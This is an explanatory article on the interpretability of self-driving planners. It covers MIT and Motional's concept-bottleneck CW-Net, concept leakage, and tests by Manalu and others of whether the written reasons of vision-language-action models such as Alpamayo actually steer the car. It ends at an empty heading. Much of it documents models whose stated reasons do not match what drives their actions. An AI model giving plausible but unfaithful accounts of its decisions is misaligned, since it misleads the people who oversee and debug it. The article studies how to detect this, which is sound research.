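A concept bottleneck builds such numbers into the network. Near the end of the network, designers insert a small layer of units and train each one to stand for a named situation, such as "close to cyclist". The layers after it receive only the values of these units, so the output depends on the input solely through the predicted concepts (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, describes the concepts as "ideally human-understandable", and much of the difficulty is in reaching that ideal.

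Training a concept bottleneck takes more data than training an ordinary planner, because a person or program has to label each scene with the concepts that apply. But the bottleneck lets a person see which situations the network has detected, and overwrite a concept's value to test whether the decision changes.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The most realistic test of this idea in driving is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version.

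CW-Net starts from a neural planner that already drives. That planner generates candidate trajectories, encodes each one together with the scene as a list of numbers, and scores it. The researchers keep the encoder and freeze it, meaning that its parameters no longer change. They replace the scoring part, so a decision now goes as follows:

1. The planner proposes a set of candidate trajectories.
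2. The frozen encoder turns the scene and each candidate into a list of numbers.
3. A concept classifier turns that list into one probability per concept.
4. A new reward layer turns the probabilities into a score.
5. The car follows the candidate with the highest score.

If s is the scene, τ a candidate trajectory, E the encoder, C the concept classifier and R the reward layer, the chosen trajectory is

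τ* = argmax over τ of R(C(E(s, τ))).

Suppose there were only two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" and "standing still", and the reward layer computed −5 times the first value minus 2 times the second. For the candidate that continues down the road, the values are 0.8 and 0.1, which gives −4.2. For the candidate that stops, they are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives −2.3, so the car stops. If the first value for continuing were below 0.42, the car would continue, so the concept values affect the decision as well as describing it. These weights are invented, and a real reward layer may be more complicated than a weighted sum.

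According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to mimic the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts wouldn't make the car drive worse.

The dashboard shows the concept values beside the planned trajectory, but no rule. In the example above, a passenger would see "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" but not the 0.42 threshold at which the car's decision changes, and would have to learn that from experience.

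### Good driving from poor concepts

Adding the bottleneck seems to reduce driving performance only slightly. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the work, puts the difference at under 1%, though two rows of the preprint's nuPlan results show differences of 1.1% to 1.3%. Even equal average scores wouldn't mean that the two planners choose the same trajectory in each scene, so CW-Net is best thought of as a new policy that drives about as well as the old one. Since the new policy is the one that drives the car, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another mostly doesn't apply.

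The concept classifier is much weaker. Kenny and colleagues report 54% accuracy, 23% precision (the share of its detections that are right) and 77% recall (the share of real cases it catches).

If a single concept had all three scores, it would apply in about 164 of 1,000 scenes. The classifier would detect it in 126 of those, miss it in 38, and wrongly report it in 422 others. So when the display showed "close to cyclist", a cyclist would be nearby about one time in four, barely better than the 16% chance without the display. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right 84% of the time.

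This is probably a bit too harsh a judgment of the display that drivers see, because precision depends on the probability threshold for counting a detection, and drivers see the probability itself. A reading of 95% may be much more trustworthy than one of 55%. Still, a lit concept is not a reliable report of what is on the road.

### Unexpected stops on a test track

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track with a safety driver. Tomov says they used an earlier, experimental version of the company's planner that had "notable gaps". That made it a good subject, because the car was more likely to do odd things that needed explaining.

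In one case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" when no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov describes the planner as hallucinating a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

The car also stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up area. According to Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech press report, the value for "close to another vehicle" had risen. After the driver changed the car's position relative to some parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on.

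In the most worrying case, the car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed it was stopping for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, which made the driver more cautious. Later analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had been braking.

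The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to take cyclists as an input. An engineer could have found this by reading the planner's configuration, without using named concepts. The driver apparently didn't know about it, though, and people have little reason to check the configuration of a car that always stops safely.

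Removing the cone shows that the cone wasn't needed for the stop, but not that the stopped-vehicle unit caused it. Testing that would require, for example, forcing the unit to a low value and seeing whether the planner chose to continue. The parked-car case looks more like a test of the concept, because the value and the behaviour changed together. However, according to the preprint, the car was running a variant in which the concept classifier sits alongside the original scoring layer and has no influence on it. The concept in that case was a useful summary of what the planner was doing, much like a tree copied from a network.

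A low value is also ambiguous. The classifier has a recall of 77%, so it misses nearly a quarter of real cases, and the value for "close to cyclist" could stay low next to a cyclist even if the planner receives cyclists as an input. The display gave the driver good reason to suspect a problem, but it took the later analysis to identify it.

### Whether the concepts helped people

Three stops on a track can't show how much the display helps people in general, so Kenny and colleagues ran an online study. They asked 120 participants how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken explanation of what the car had done. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw the concepts and 5.46 among those who didn't.

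So the concepts made people much less willing to accept a wrong theory, which can save an engineer from investigating the wrong cause. But this doesn't mean people can predict what the car will do. Someone who has learned that the planner was reacting to a nonexistent vehicle, and not to the cone, still doesn't know where on the road it will next make that mistake.

According to The Rundown, the published version includes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a separate study that analysed data from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that the concepts improved predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. Centrum.cz reports that the benefit was largest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition.

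The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because it shows that people didn't do better merely because they had more numbers to look at. But in the 99-person study, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings. If participants were predicting how that car would move, the planner's concepts can't have caused its movement. "Approaching stopped vehicle" could still help, since human drivers also brake for stopped vehicles. The result would then show that the display is informative about traffic, but it would be weaker evidence that the display lets people anticipate the planner, especially when the planner is wrong.

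### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions", which he said "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". He is claiming that the concepts help produce the action. This is true by construction for the scoring step in the main version of CW-Net, because the reward layer receives only the concepts.

It also means that a concept can correctly explain the planner's decision even when it misdescribes the road. If the stopped-vehicle unit reads 0.8 on an empty road and the car stops as a result, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains why it stopped. The low precision is therefore not a direct objection to the claim. Someone debugging the car needs the display to show false detections that affect the driving.

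But scoring is only one of the steps that determine how the car moves. In Tomov's own account of the cyclist, the backup system braked and no concept was involved, which contradicts his claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The candidates matter too, as they did for FLoRA's rules. In a fourth case from the track, which the researchers dropped, a concept was active when the car stopped, but the trajectory generator had caused the stop. A driver watching the display would have seen a plausible reason, with no hint that it was wrong.

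The concepts explain CW-Net's decisions but may not explain the original planner's. If the original planner's encoder holds some information about cyclists that the concept classifier fails to extract, CW-Net will ignore cyclists where the original would have reacted to them. "Close to cyclist: 5%" would then be true of CW-Net but would not be a reliable guide to the original.

### When a unit carries more than its name

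The deeper problem is that a unit's value can contain information that has nothing to do with its label. Researchers call this concept leakage.

In the example with the invented weights, the car stops if the stopped-vehicle value for continuing is above 0.42. Suppose there is no stopped vehicle, and the unit reads 0.40 on a dry road and 0.45 on a wet one. The car will continue on the dry road and stop on the wet one. The decision passes through the unit, so the design is working as intended. But a passenger would see roughly the same reading both times and couldn't tell that the car stopped because of the wet road.

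*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed how much information can get through in this way. The researchers took a standard set of handwritten digit images, removed every four and five, and trained a network to output the probability that a digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. The true answer to both was now always no, so these concepts should have been useless for any other task. The researchers then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

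This works because a probability also reflects how closely an image resembles a four. A nine probably looks more like a four than a two does, so a slightly raised "four" value hints that the digit is odd. The researchers had finished training the first network before they introduced the odd-even task, so its training did not reward passing on this hint, but the second network still learned to use it.

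Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts omits something important. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The correct answer was yes if at least two were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of the concepts. In half of the cases, exactly one of those two is true and the answer depends on the third. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network using the true values of the two concepts got 0.875. The bottleneck model got 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept.

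A planner with no unit for traffic lights would be in a similar position. Training would reward it for stopping at red lights, and it might learn to do so most easily by slightly shifting the value of its "approaching stopped vehicle" unit whenever the light is red. The car would stop correctly, and the display would show a plausible reason, since there are often stopped vehicles at red lights.

None of the obvious remedies fully stops the leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled spare unit to capture whatever the named concepts left out, but it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the others. Making the units statistically uncorrelated didn't stop the leakage either. Rounding each value to yes or no helps, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* also describes leakage as weaker with yes-or-no concepts, but some remains.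 Rounding would also be awkward for a planner that has to rank trajectories. Two slightly different swerves around a parked van would often get identical answers to every concept, so the reward layer couldn't choose between them.

### How much CW-Net might leak

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how much more accurate a model is with its own predicted concepts than the best possible predictor would be with the true ones. For the digits, that is 69% minus 50%, or 19 percentage points. An equivalent test for CW-Net would compare its driving with that of the best possible planner given only the correct concept labels.

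The published scores give some reason to suspect leakage. CW-Net drives almost as well as the original planner, although its concepts are right only 54% of the time. If the reward layer depended on whether there was a stopped vehicle ahead, so many false detections should make the driving worse. One explanation is that the reward layer uses a lot of other information that the concept values carry about each trajectory. The training would encourage this if the classifier had to help mimic the original planner as well as match the labels. But most benchmark driving may be easy enough that the errors don't matter, or the reward layer may have learned to ignore the unreliable concepts.

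Correcting the concepts by hand would help to distinguish a planner that uses them as their names suggest from a leaky one. Replacing a wrong value with the true one should improve the first planner's driving or leave it unchanged. It may make the leaky planner drive worse, because the correction also removes any other information the value carried. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this effect in other concept models.

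*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is benign, and that a model needs it when its list of concepts is incomplete. For driving this seems hard to dispute, because no list of a manageable length will cover everything that matters on a road. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* also identifies having too few concepts as one cause of leakage, along with a concept predictor that is too simple. A planner that used only its named concepts would be easier to predict but would probably drive worse. One that leaks freely can match the original planner's driving, but the concept names become less informative about what it will do. The driving score can't show where CW-Net falls between these two, because leakage tends to raise the score.

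### The researchers' reply and the limits they state

The main defence of the weak concepts is that poor detection is itself informative. The encoder is frozen, so if a classifier can't find cyclists in its output, the information may not be there. Centrum.cz makes this point about the bicycle concept, whose poor detection scores were a sign of the planner's problem with cyclists.

The defence is good for cyclists, because the planner never received them as an input and no classifier could have done well. It's less convincing in general, because a classifier can also do badly when the labels are noisy or the concept is vague ("close" to a vehicle could mean 2 m or 10 m). Nobody can tell these problems from a real blind spot by the score alone, least of all a driver in a moving car.

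According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. They also note that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production version would have to avoid distracting them. It is still unknown whether the display prevents crashes. Centrum.cz reports that several of the researchers have ties to Motional and that there is a patent application for the method, both of which the paper declares. A test by another group on another company's planner would therefore be especially valuable.

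## Driving models trained to write their reasons

CW-Net's display gave the safety driver a few probabilities, and the driver had to work out how they related to what the car did. A sentence such as "slowing down because the light ahead is red" is easier to use because it gives both an action and a cause. Researchers have therefore trained driving models to write such a sentence for each decision. But a network can learn to write sensible reasons for braking while it brakes for other reasons. Whether the written reasons match the real ones depends largely on how the network learns to write them and whether the text can affect the car's path.

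### Early systems and the BDD-X dataset

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, distinguished introspective explanations, which reflect the controller's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. They thought rationalizations could help people accept self-driving cars but would be less useful for understanding what causes a car's behaviour.

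Their controller gives each region of the camera image a weight, known as attention, and uses the weighted regions to set the car's acceleration and change of course. A second network writes the sentence. In one introspective version, this network receives the controller's weighted regions directly. In another, it learns its own weights and is penalized when they differ from the controller's. The version that writes rationalizations is not penalized for such differences.

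Sharing attention is a fairly weak link between the written reason and the controller's action. Both networks could attend to the back of a van, but the sentence could mention the van slowing down while the controller responded to its brake lights.

To train their model to write explanations, Kim and colleagues created the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) from 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and typed what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. The dataset covers 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 actions. *X-Blocks* (2026) still describes it as a benchmark for explainable driving.

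Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reference explanations are often rationalizations, since an observer wrote them and not the driver. Nobody can write down the controller's real reasons as training data. So when they report that aligning the attention generally improved the explanations, they mean that the generated sentences came closer to the annotators'. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

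### How NVIDIA labels causes

Current systems are usually vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take in images and text and produce both text and a driving path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a well-documented example. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model to write a "chain of causation", usually a sentence or two linking a driving decision to its causes.

The researchers wanted to avoid several faults in earlier datasets. Some explanations, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply any action. Others cited things that had no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. Annotators who could watch the whole video sometimes named causes that appeared only after the driver had acted.

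NVIDIA's labelling procedure for a sudden event, such as a car braking ahead, works like this:

1. A program finds the moment about half a second before the recorded car changes its behaviour.
2. The labeller watches the two seconds before that moment and lists anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing.
3. The labeller watches the next six seconds and picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15.
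4. The labeller writes a sentence that connects the decision to causes from step 2.

People label or check roughly a tenth of the data. Large models such as GPT-5 label the rest, with the car's recorded trajectory as an extra input. The dataset has 700,000 video segments. According to the researchers, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 did the scoring and could favour its own labels, but its scores matched human graders' 92% of the time.

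These labels are more precise than those in BDD-X, but they are still an observer's account of someone else's driving. The labeller identifies what the car did and then looks for a cause in the preceding two seconds. The network learns to write the reason such an observer would give, which may differ from what produces its own trajectory.

The labelling rules also affect what a reader can infer. Labellers prefer the immediate cause, so if the car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should mention the stopped car and leave out the light. A reader of that label can't tell whether the car would have stopped at the light if no car had been ahead.

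### Supervised training and the reward for agreement

In supervised training, the network receives a scene and learns to reproduce the reference sentence followed by the recorded trajectory. It handles both as a sequence of tokens, which are small units such as a word or part of one. A trajectory takes 128 tokens, one for acceleration and one for curvature at each of 64 points.

The network learns to predict each trajectory token from the scene and the sentence together. If the images alone can predict the trajectory, training does little to make the network use the sentence. NVIDIA's researchers found that the text and the path could contradict each other after this stage. In one case, the text correctly described the car stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed.

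They then used reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of text and trajectory, and training makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

- Another AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference sentence.
- A rule-based program checks whether the text and the trajectory agree.
- A trajectory score penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path.

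For the agreement check, the program converts the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is

r = 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and r = 0 otherwise.

Text that the program can't interpret also gets 0. The table gives results for a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters. ADE is the average displacement error between the planned and recorded trajectories.

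| Training | Text score | Agreement | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With text reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With text and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With text, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the text made the sentences much better, but they agreed less with the path. Someone judging the model by its explanations would have preferred this version to the supervised one, even though its explanations predicted the car's behaviour less well.

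Adding the agreement reward raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.85, which the paper reports as a 37% gain. But the text and the path still failed the check in about one case in seven. The model apparently trained on this same check, so a different test of agreement might show a smaller gain.

The check covers only the action, not the stated cause. If the car stops for a red light and the model writes "stopping for a pedestrian", the pair still receives the full agreement score. The grader may catch the mistake, but only because the reference sentence mentions the light, since it has no information about what the network responded to.

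Training can also raise agreement without giving the text any influence over the path. Suppose the planned path always stops at a crossing, while the text reads "stop" half the time and "continue" otherwise. The reward makes "stop" more likely, so the text describes the path better even though the path never depended on it. This probably doesn't fully explain Alpamayo's result, because the average displacement error also fell by 9%, so the paths must have changed too. The grader may have moved the text closer to the reference, while the agreement reward moved the path closer to the text.

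### The released models and what runs in the car

These results don't describe the Alpamayo-R1 model that other researchers can download. That model had supervised training only, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). It is also about 20 times larger than the one in the table, so even the 0.62 may not apply to it. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was released in March 2026 and did get reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

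Alpamayo 2 Super followed in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, and its training included reinforcement learning. NVIDIA suggests using it offline to teach smaller models, evaluate them and label data. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models in general as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". A developer could distil one into a smaller model that drives the car but writes no reasons. If an inspector then ran the teacher on a recorded scene, the teacher's reason might not explain what the smaller model did.

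A driving model can write its reasons as it drives, but this takes time. In the Alpamayo-R1 paper, the model needed 99 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 to write a 40-token explanation. Without the explanation, each decision would have taken 29 milliseconds. The paper also reports that the model drove a car on city streets without human intervention, but it doesn't give the distance.

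In November 2026, NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a two-billion-parameter version for onboard use. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) says the model writes its reasoning "only when needed", to save computing time during routine driving. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives the time from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds.

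A passenger in such a car would therefore often have no written explanation to read. This seems fine on an empty road. But if the model fails to detect a hazard, it may treat the scene as routine and write nothing, so investigators could lack an explanation for the decisions they most want to understand.

### How text can reach the path

Whether a written reason can influence the car depends on how the designers connect the text to the part that produces the path.

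In AutoVLA, a single network writes the reasoning and then produces the path as further tokens. It computes each token from everything before it, as Manalu and colleagues explain, so changing a word in the reasoning directly changes the input for the path. But the network may have learned to give that word almost no weight.

In Alpamayo, the trajectory generator is separate from the language model that writes the sentence, but it receives that model's stored calculations for the sentence and the other inputs. It starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them over several steps, so the same scene and sentence can lead to different paths.

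The sentence is only a small part of what the generator receives. With four images from each of four cameras and 160 tokens per image, there would be 2,560 image tokens and about 40 text tokens. Token counts don't measure influence, but the generator has plenty of other information to plan from. The stored calculations for each word also contain information about the images that came before it, so a path could depend on those calculations without depending on what the words mean.

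The reinforcement learning used trajectories written as tokens, but the separate generator produces the path when the car drives. The 0.85 agreement figure seems to describe the token trajectories, so agreement with the path the car would follow could be higher or lower.

The language model in *ORION* (2025) answers questions about the scene and then produces a planning token, which is a list of numbers. The planner receives this token instead of the written answers, so the answers can affect the path only by changing the token. A person can't read the token to check whether it matches the answers.

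Text can't influence the path if the planner never receives it, directly or indirectly. In Kim and colleagues' system, for example, the controller first chooses the acceleration and course, then passes them to the text generator. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers, warns that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

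Training on language can still improve driving in such a design. *OmniDrive* (2024) uses simulated and recorded trajectories to create questions and answers that involve reasoning about what would happen if the car drove differently (counterfactual reasoning). Learning to answer these questions could improve the network's internal representation of the road, which would help a planner that uses this representation even if it never receives the written answers. The better planning scores that *OmniDrive* reports are therefore not evidence that the text affects how the car drives.

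In difficult scenes, the version of Alpamayo-R1 that writes reasons had a 12% lower trajectory error than one trained without them. In 75 simulated drives, it left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the other version. Here too, the improvement could come from what the network learned during training, from the text it writes while driving, or from both. The paper also reports 25% fewer close encounters, but that is a fall from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error.

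### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have stopped using text for the intermediate reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue that language describes positions and movements poorly, that writing long explanations takes too long, and that the resulting action may contradict the text. Tang and colleagues add that words can be similar or different in ways that don't matter for driving. For example, "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" mean very different things, but a car has to steer round both.

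Tan and colleagues' model, LCDrive, proposes one second of driving and then predicts numbers that summarise where nearby road users will be. It repeats these two steps one second at a time, and by default works through two alternative futures before producing a final trajectory. The researchers first train it on proposals from an ordinary driving model, paired with recorded traffic, and then use reinforcement learning that rewards only closeness to the recorded trajectory. They report that LCDrive is faster and plans better trajectories than a model that reasons in text.

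An engineer could still draw LCDrive's proposed movements on a map, because they use the same tokens as the final path. But the predictions about other road users are unlabelled numbers, and the model outputs no reason for preferring one future to another. The final trajectory also need not follow either proposal. Passengers no longer get an explanation, though this may matter less than it seems if the text never influenced the path.

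A weakness of the first stage of training is that other vehicles don't react to the car. When the model proposes a movement that the recorded car didn't make, the researchers recalculate where the other vehicles would be relative to the car's new position, but those vehicles still follow their recorded paths. The model therefore can't learn from this stage that a driver might brake if the car pulls out in front.

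### Separate scores for text and driving

Evaluators usually compare a model's written reasons with reference sentences and its trajectory with a recording. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, scores 0.433 for reasoning on one benchmark, and on a set of difficult scenes the closest of six trajectories has an average error of 0.911 m. Manalu and colleagues point out that doing well on both measures doesn't show that the trajectory depends on the written reasons.

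Older text scores count the words a model's reason shares with a reference sentence, so "stopping because the light is green" scores nearly as well as "stopping because the light is red". AI graders can catch such mistakes, and NVIDIA now has one, AlpaJudge, with a version that works without a reference sentence. But a grade for how well a reason suits the scene doesn't show whether the network used that reason.

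Even high agreement between a model's written reasons and its path doesn't show that the two are connected. Suppose one program writes reasons and a separate program plans trajectories. If each gets the recorded manoeuvre right in 90% of scenes, both are right in at least 80%, so they agree at least that often with no connection between them. To test for a connection, Manalu and colleagues edited the models' written reasons and found that this changed the paths much less than blanking the cameras did.

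## Tests of whether the written reason steers the car

Since a written reason can agree with a car's path without affecting it, researchers have to change something and see whether the path changes. They have done this in three ways:

- They train one version of a model with written reasons and another without, and compare how well the two drive.
- They keep the scene fixed, replace the reason that the model wrote, and let it plan a path from the replacement.
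- They change the scene, for example by erasing a pedestrian from the images, and check how the text and the path respond.

Replacing the written reason is the only direct test of whether a particular model's text affects its path. Comparing two trained versions of a model instead shows whether it needs written reasons to drive well. Changing the scene may change both the text and the path, even if neither depends on the other.

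### Training with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built about 50,000 training examples from the nuPlan recordings. Each has camera images, a written chain of reasoning and the path the human driver took. Each also has "textual priors", their term for the car's current motion, past positions and route written out as text. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out different parts of the examples each time.

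The table gives scores out of 100 for planning three seconds ahead. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the recorded one. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulator among vehicles that follow their recorded paths.

| Left out | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Reasoning and images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
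| Past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| All textual priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the score. More surprisingly, leaving out the images as well barely changed it either. Even in scenes where the car starts a left turn, the blind version scored 87.3 in the open-loop test and the full version 87.0. Leaving out the textual priors, however, lowered the score by 38 points.

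Song and colleagues propose a "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis" to explain this. In their view, the model learns to plan from the textual priors as a shortcut, and its reasoning is a by-product of training that has little effect on the path.

But these scores may be due as much to the test as to the model. A car that has been travelling along a straight road at 10 m/s will probably be about 30 m further on in three seconds, and a model can predict this from the car's past motion alone. Song and colleagues themselves blame the benchmark for rewarding such shortcuts. If a model can pass a test without any information about the scene, the test can't show whether reasoning about the scene would help when the scene matters.

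The comparison is also between separately trained models. A model that never learned to write reasons may have learned to plan the same path in another way. That would show that the reasons aren't necessary for planning the path, but the model trained to write them might still use them.

Song and colleagues therefore also replaced the written decision at test time with an incompatible one from another scenario. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, but that score is coarse. A planned path can be up to 6 m off at its worst point without counting as a miss, so the swap could have moved many paths by a metre or two without affecting the score. The closed-loop score, which covers collisions, speeding and comfort, fell by only 0.2 points. This is stronger evidence that the written decision has little effect on the driving.

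Their most convincing evidence comes from changing the priors. In a version of the model given extra reinforcement learning, they altered the text input so that the car seemed to be drifting sideways at a tenth of its speed. This moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 m on average, although the images showed no drift. They also mirrored the car's past positions, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasoning for the original manoeuvre but planned a path in the opposite direction.

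### Rewriting the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested four models that other groups had already trained: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its text, replaced some or all of it, and had the model plan a path with the same images and the same random seed. They used five edits:

- They deleted the text.
- They replaced it with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as dots.
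- They inserted a decision that the model had written for another scene.
- They negated the decision with a fixed template. For example, "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" round a truck on the right became "nudge right" round a truck on the left.

A network may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also fed each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect. For an edit T in scene s, the score is

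Δ(s) = D(a_T, a_own) − D(a_para, a_own),

where a_own is the path planned from the model's own text, a_T the path after the edit and a_para the path after the paraphrase. D is the distance between two paths, here the average displacement error.

Suppose a car travelling at 6 m/s plans to stop for a pedestrian. The table gives invented distances along the road, in metres, for the next four seconds.

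| Text | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Paraphrase | 5.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| "No need to stop" | 5.2 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 11.4 |

The paraphrase moves the four points by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, or 0.3 m on average. The opposite decision moves them by 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 m, or 1.25 m on average. The score is 1.25 − 0.3 = 0.95 m, the part of the change that the researchers attribute to the meaning. But a car that kept its speed would be 24 m down the road after four seconds, so this one is still braking for the pedestrian.

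The subtraction ignores direction. If the paraphrase moved a path 0.3 m to the left and the opposite decision moved it 0.3 m to the right, the score would be zero.

To put the scores on a common scale, Manalu and colleagues measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. If blanking the cameras moved the path by an average of 5 m and editing the text moved it by an average of 0.95 m, the text's effect would be 19% of the cameras' effect.

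### How the four models responded

The researchers tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about recorded drives. They tested both Alpamayo models, and AutoVLA again, on 349 events from an NVIDIA dataset. The table gives each edit's average effect as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Deleted | Dots | Other scene's decision | Negated | Rewritten |
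|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with the wrong text did. Both apparently depend on having something where the reasoning normally goes, but its content matters much less. This is unsurprising for ORION, because its planner never receives the written answers directly.

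Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model to respond substantially to all three changes of decision. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect, at 19.5% of the scale, or 22.6% if D is the distance between the ends of the paths. But deleting the model's text moved the path hardly any more than paraphrasing it did. So inserting a wrong decision into the text can influence this model, but the reasons it normally writes seem to add little to its plan.

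Alpamayo-R1 responded to the rewritten decisions but barely to the negated ones, even though both reverse the original decision. This may be because the negation template doesn't resemble the sentences the model learned to write. A decision from another scene does, but it may refer to things that aren't in the current one, such as speed bumps.

Manalu and colleagues report that the two Alpamayo models differ only in Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning. This may have given the text more influence, perhaps through a reward for agreement between text and path. Another test supports the contrast with ORION. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) used a benchmark called VLADriveBench and found in simulated drives that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its actions while ORION's doesn't.

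### What 19.5% means

Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the model's information about the road, and it moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 m on average. This makes it a severe comparison, since few changes to a sentence should move the path that far.

For example, suppose the researchers change a written nudge of 0.7 m to the right into one of 0.7 m to the left, and the path follows the new text completely. If the car moves sideways at a steady rate, the original and new paths end 1.4 m apart and are 0.7 m apart on average. That average is 21% of the camera effect, so 19.5% could mean that the model followed its text almost perfectly.

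For speed changes, the same percentage would mean Alpamayo-1.5 hardly responded. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 10 m/s, a car that keeps its speed covers 64 m in that time, while one that brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 25 m. The two paths end 39 m apart, but rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by only 2.1 m on average.

Very different patterns can also produce the same average. Every path might have moved by about 2 m, or one path in twenty might have moved by 42 m while the rest did not move. In the second case, the text would be irrelevant to most drives but decisive in a few. A more informative test would compare each path with the one the car would take if it followed the new text. Manalu and colleagues' scale can show that one edit had more effect than another, but not how closely the model followed either.

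### Changing the scene

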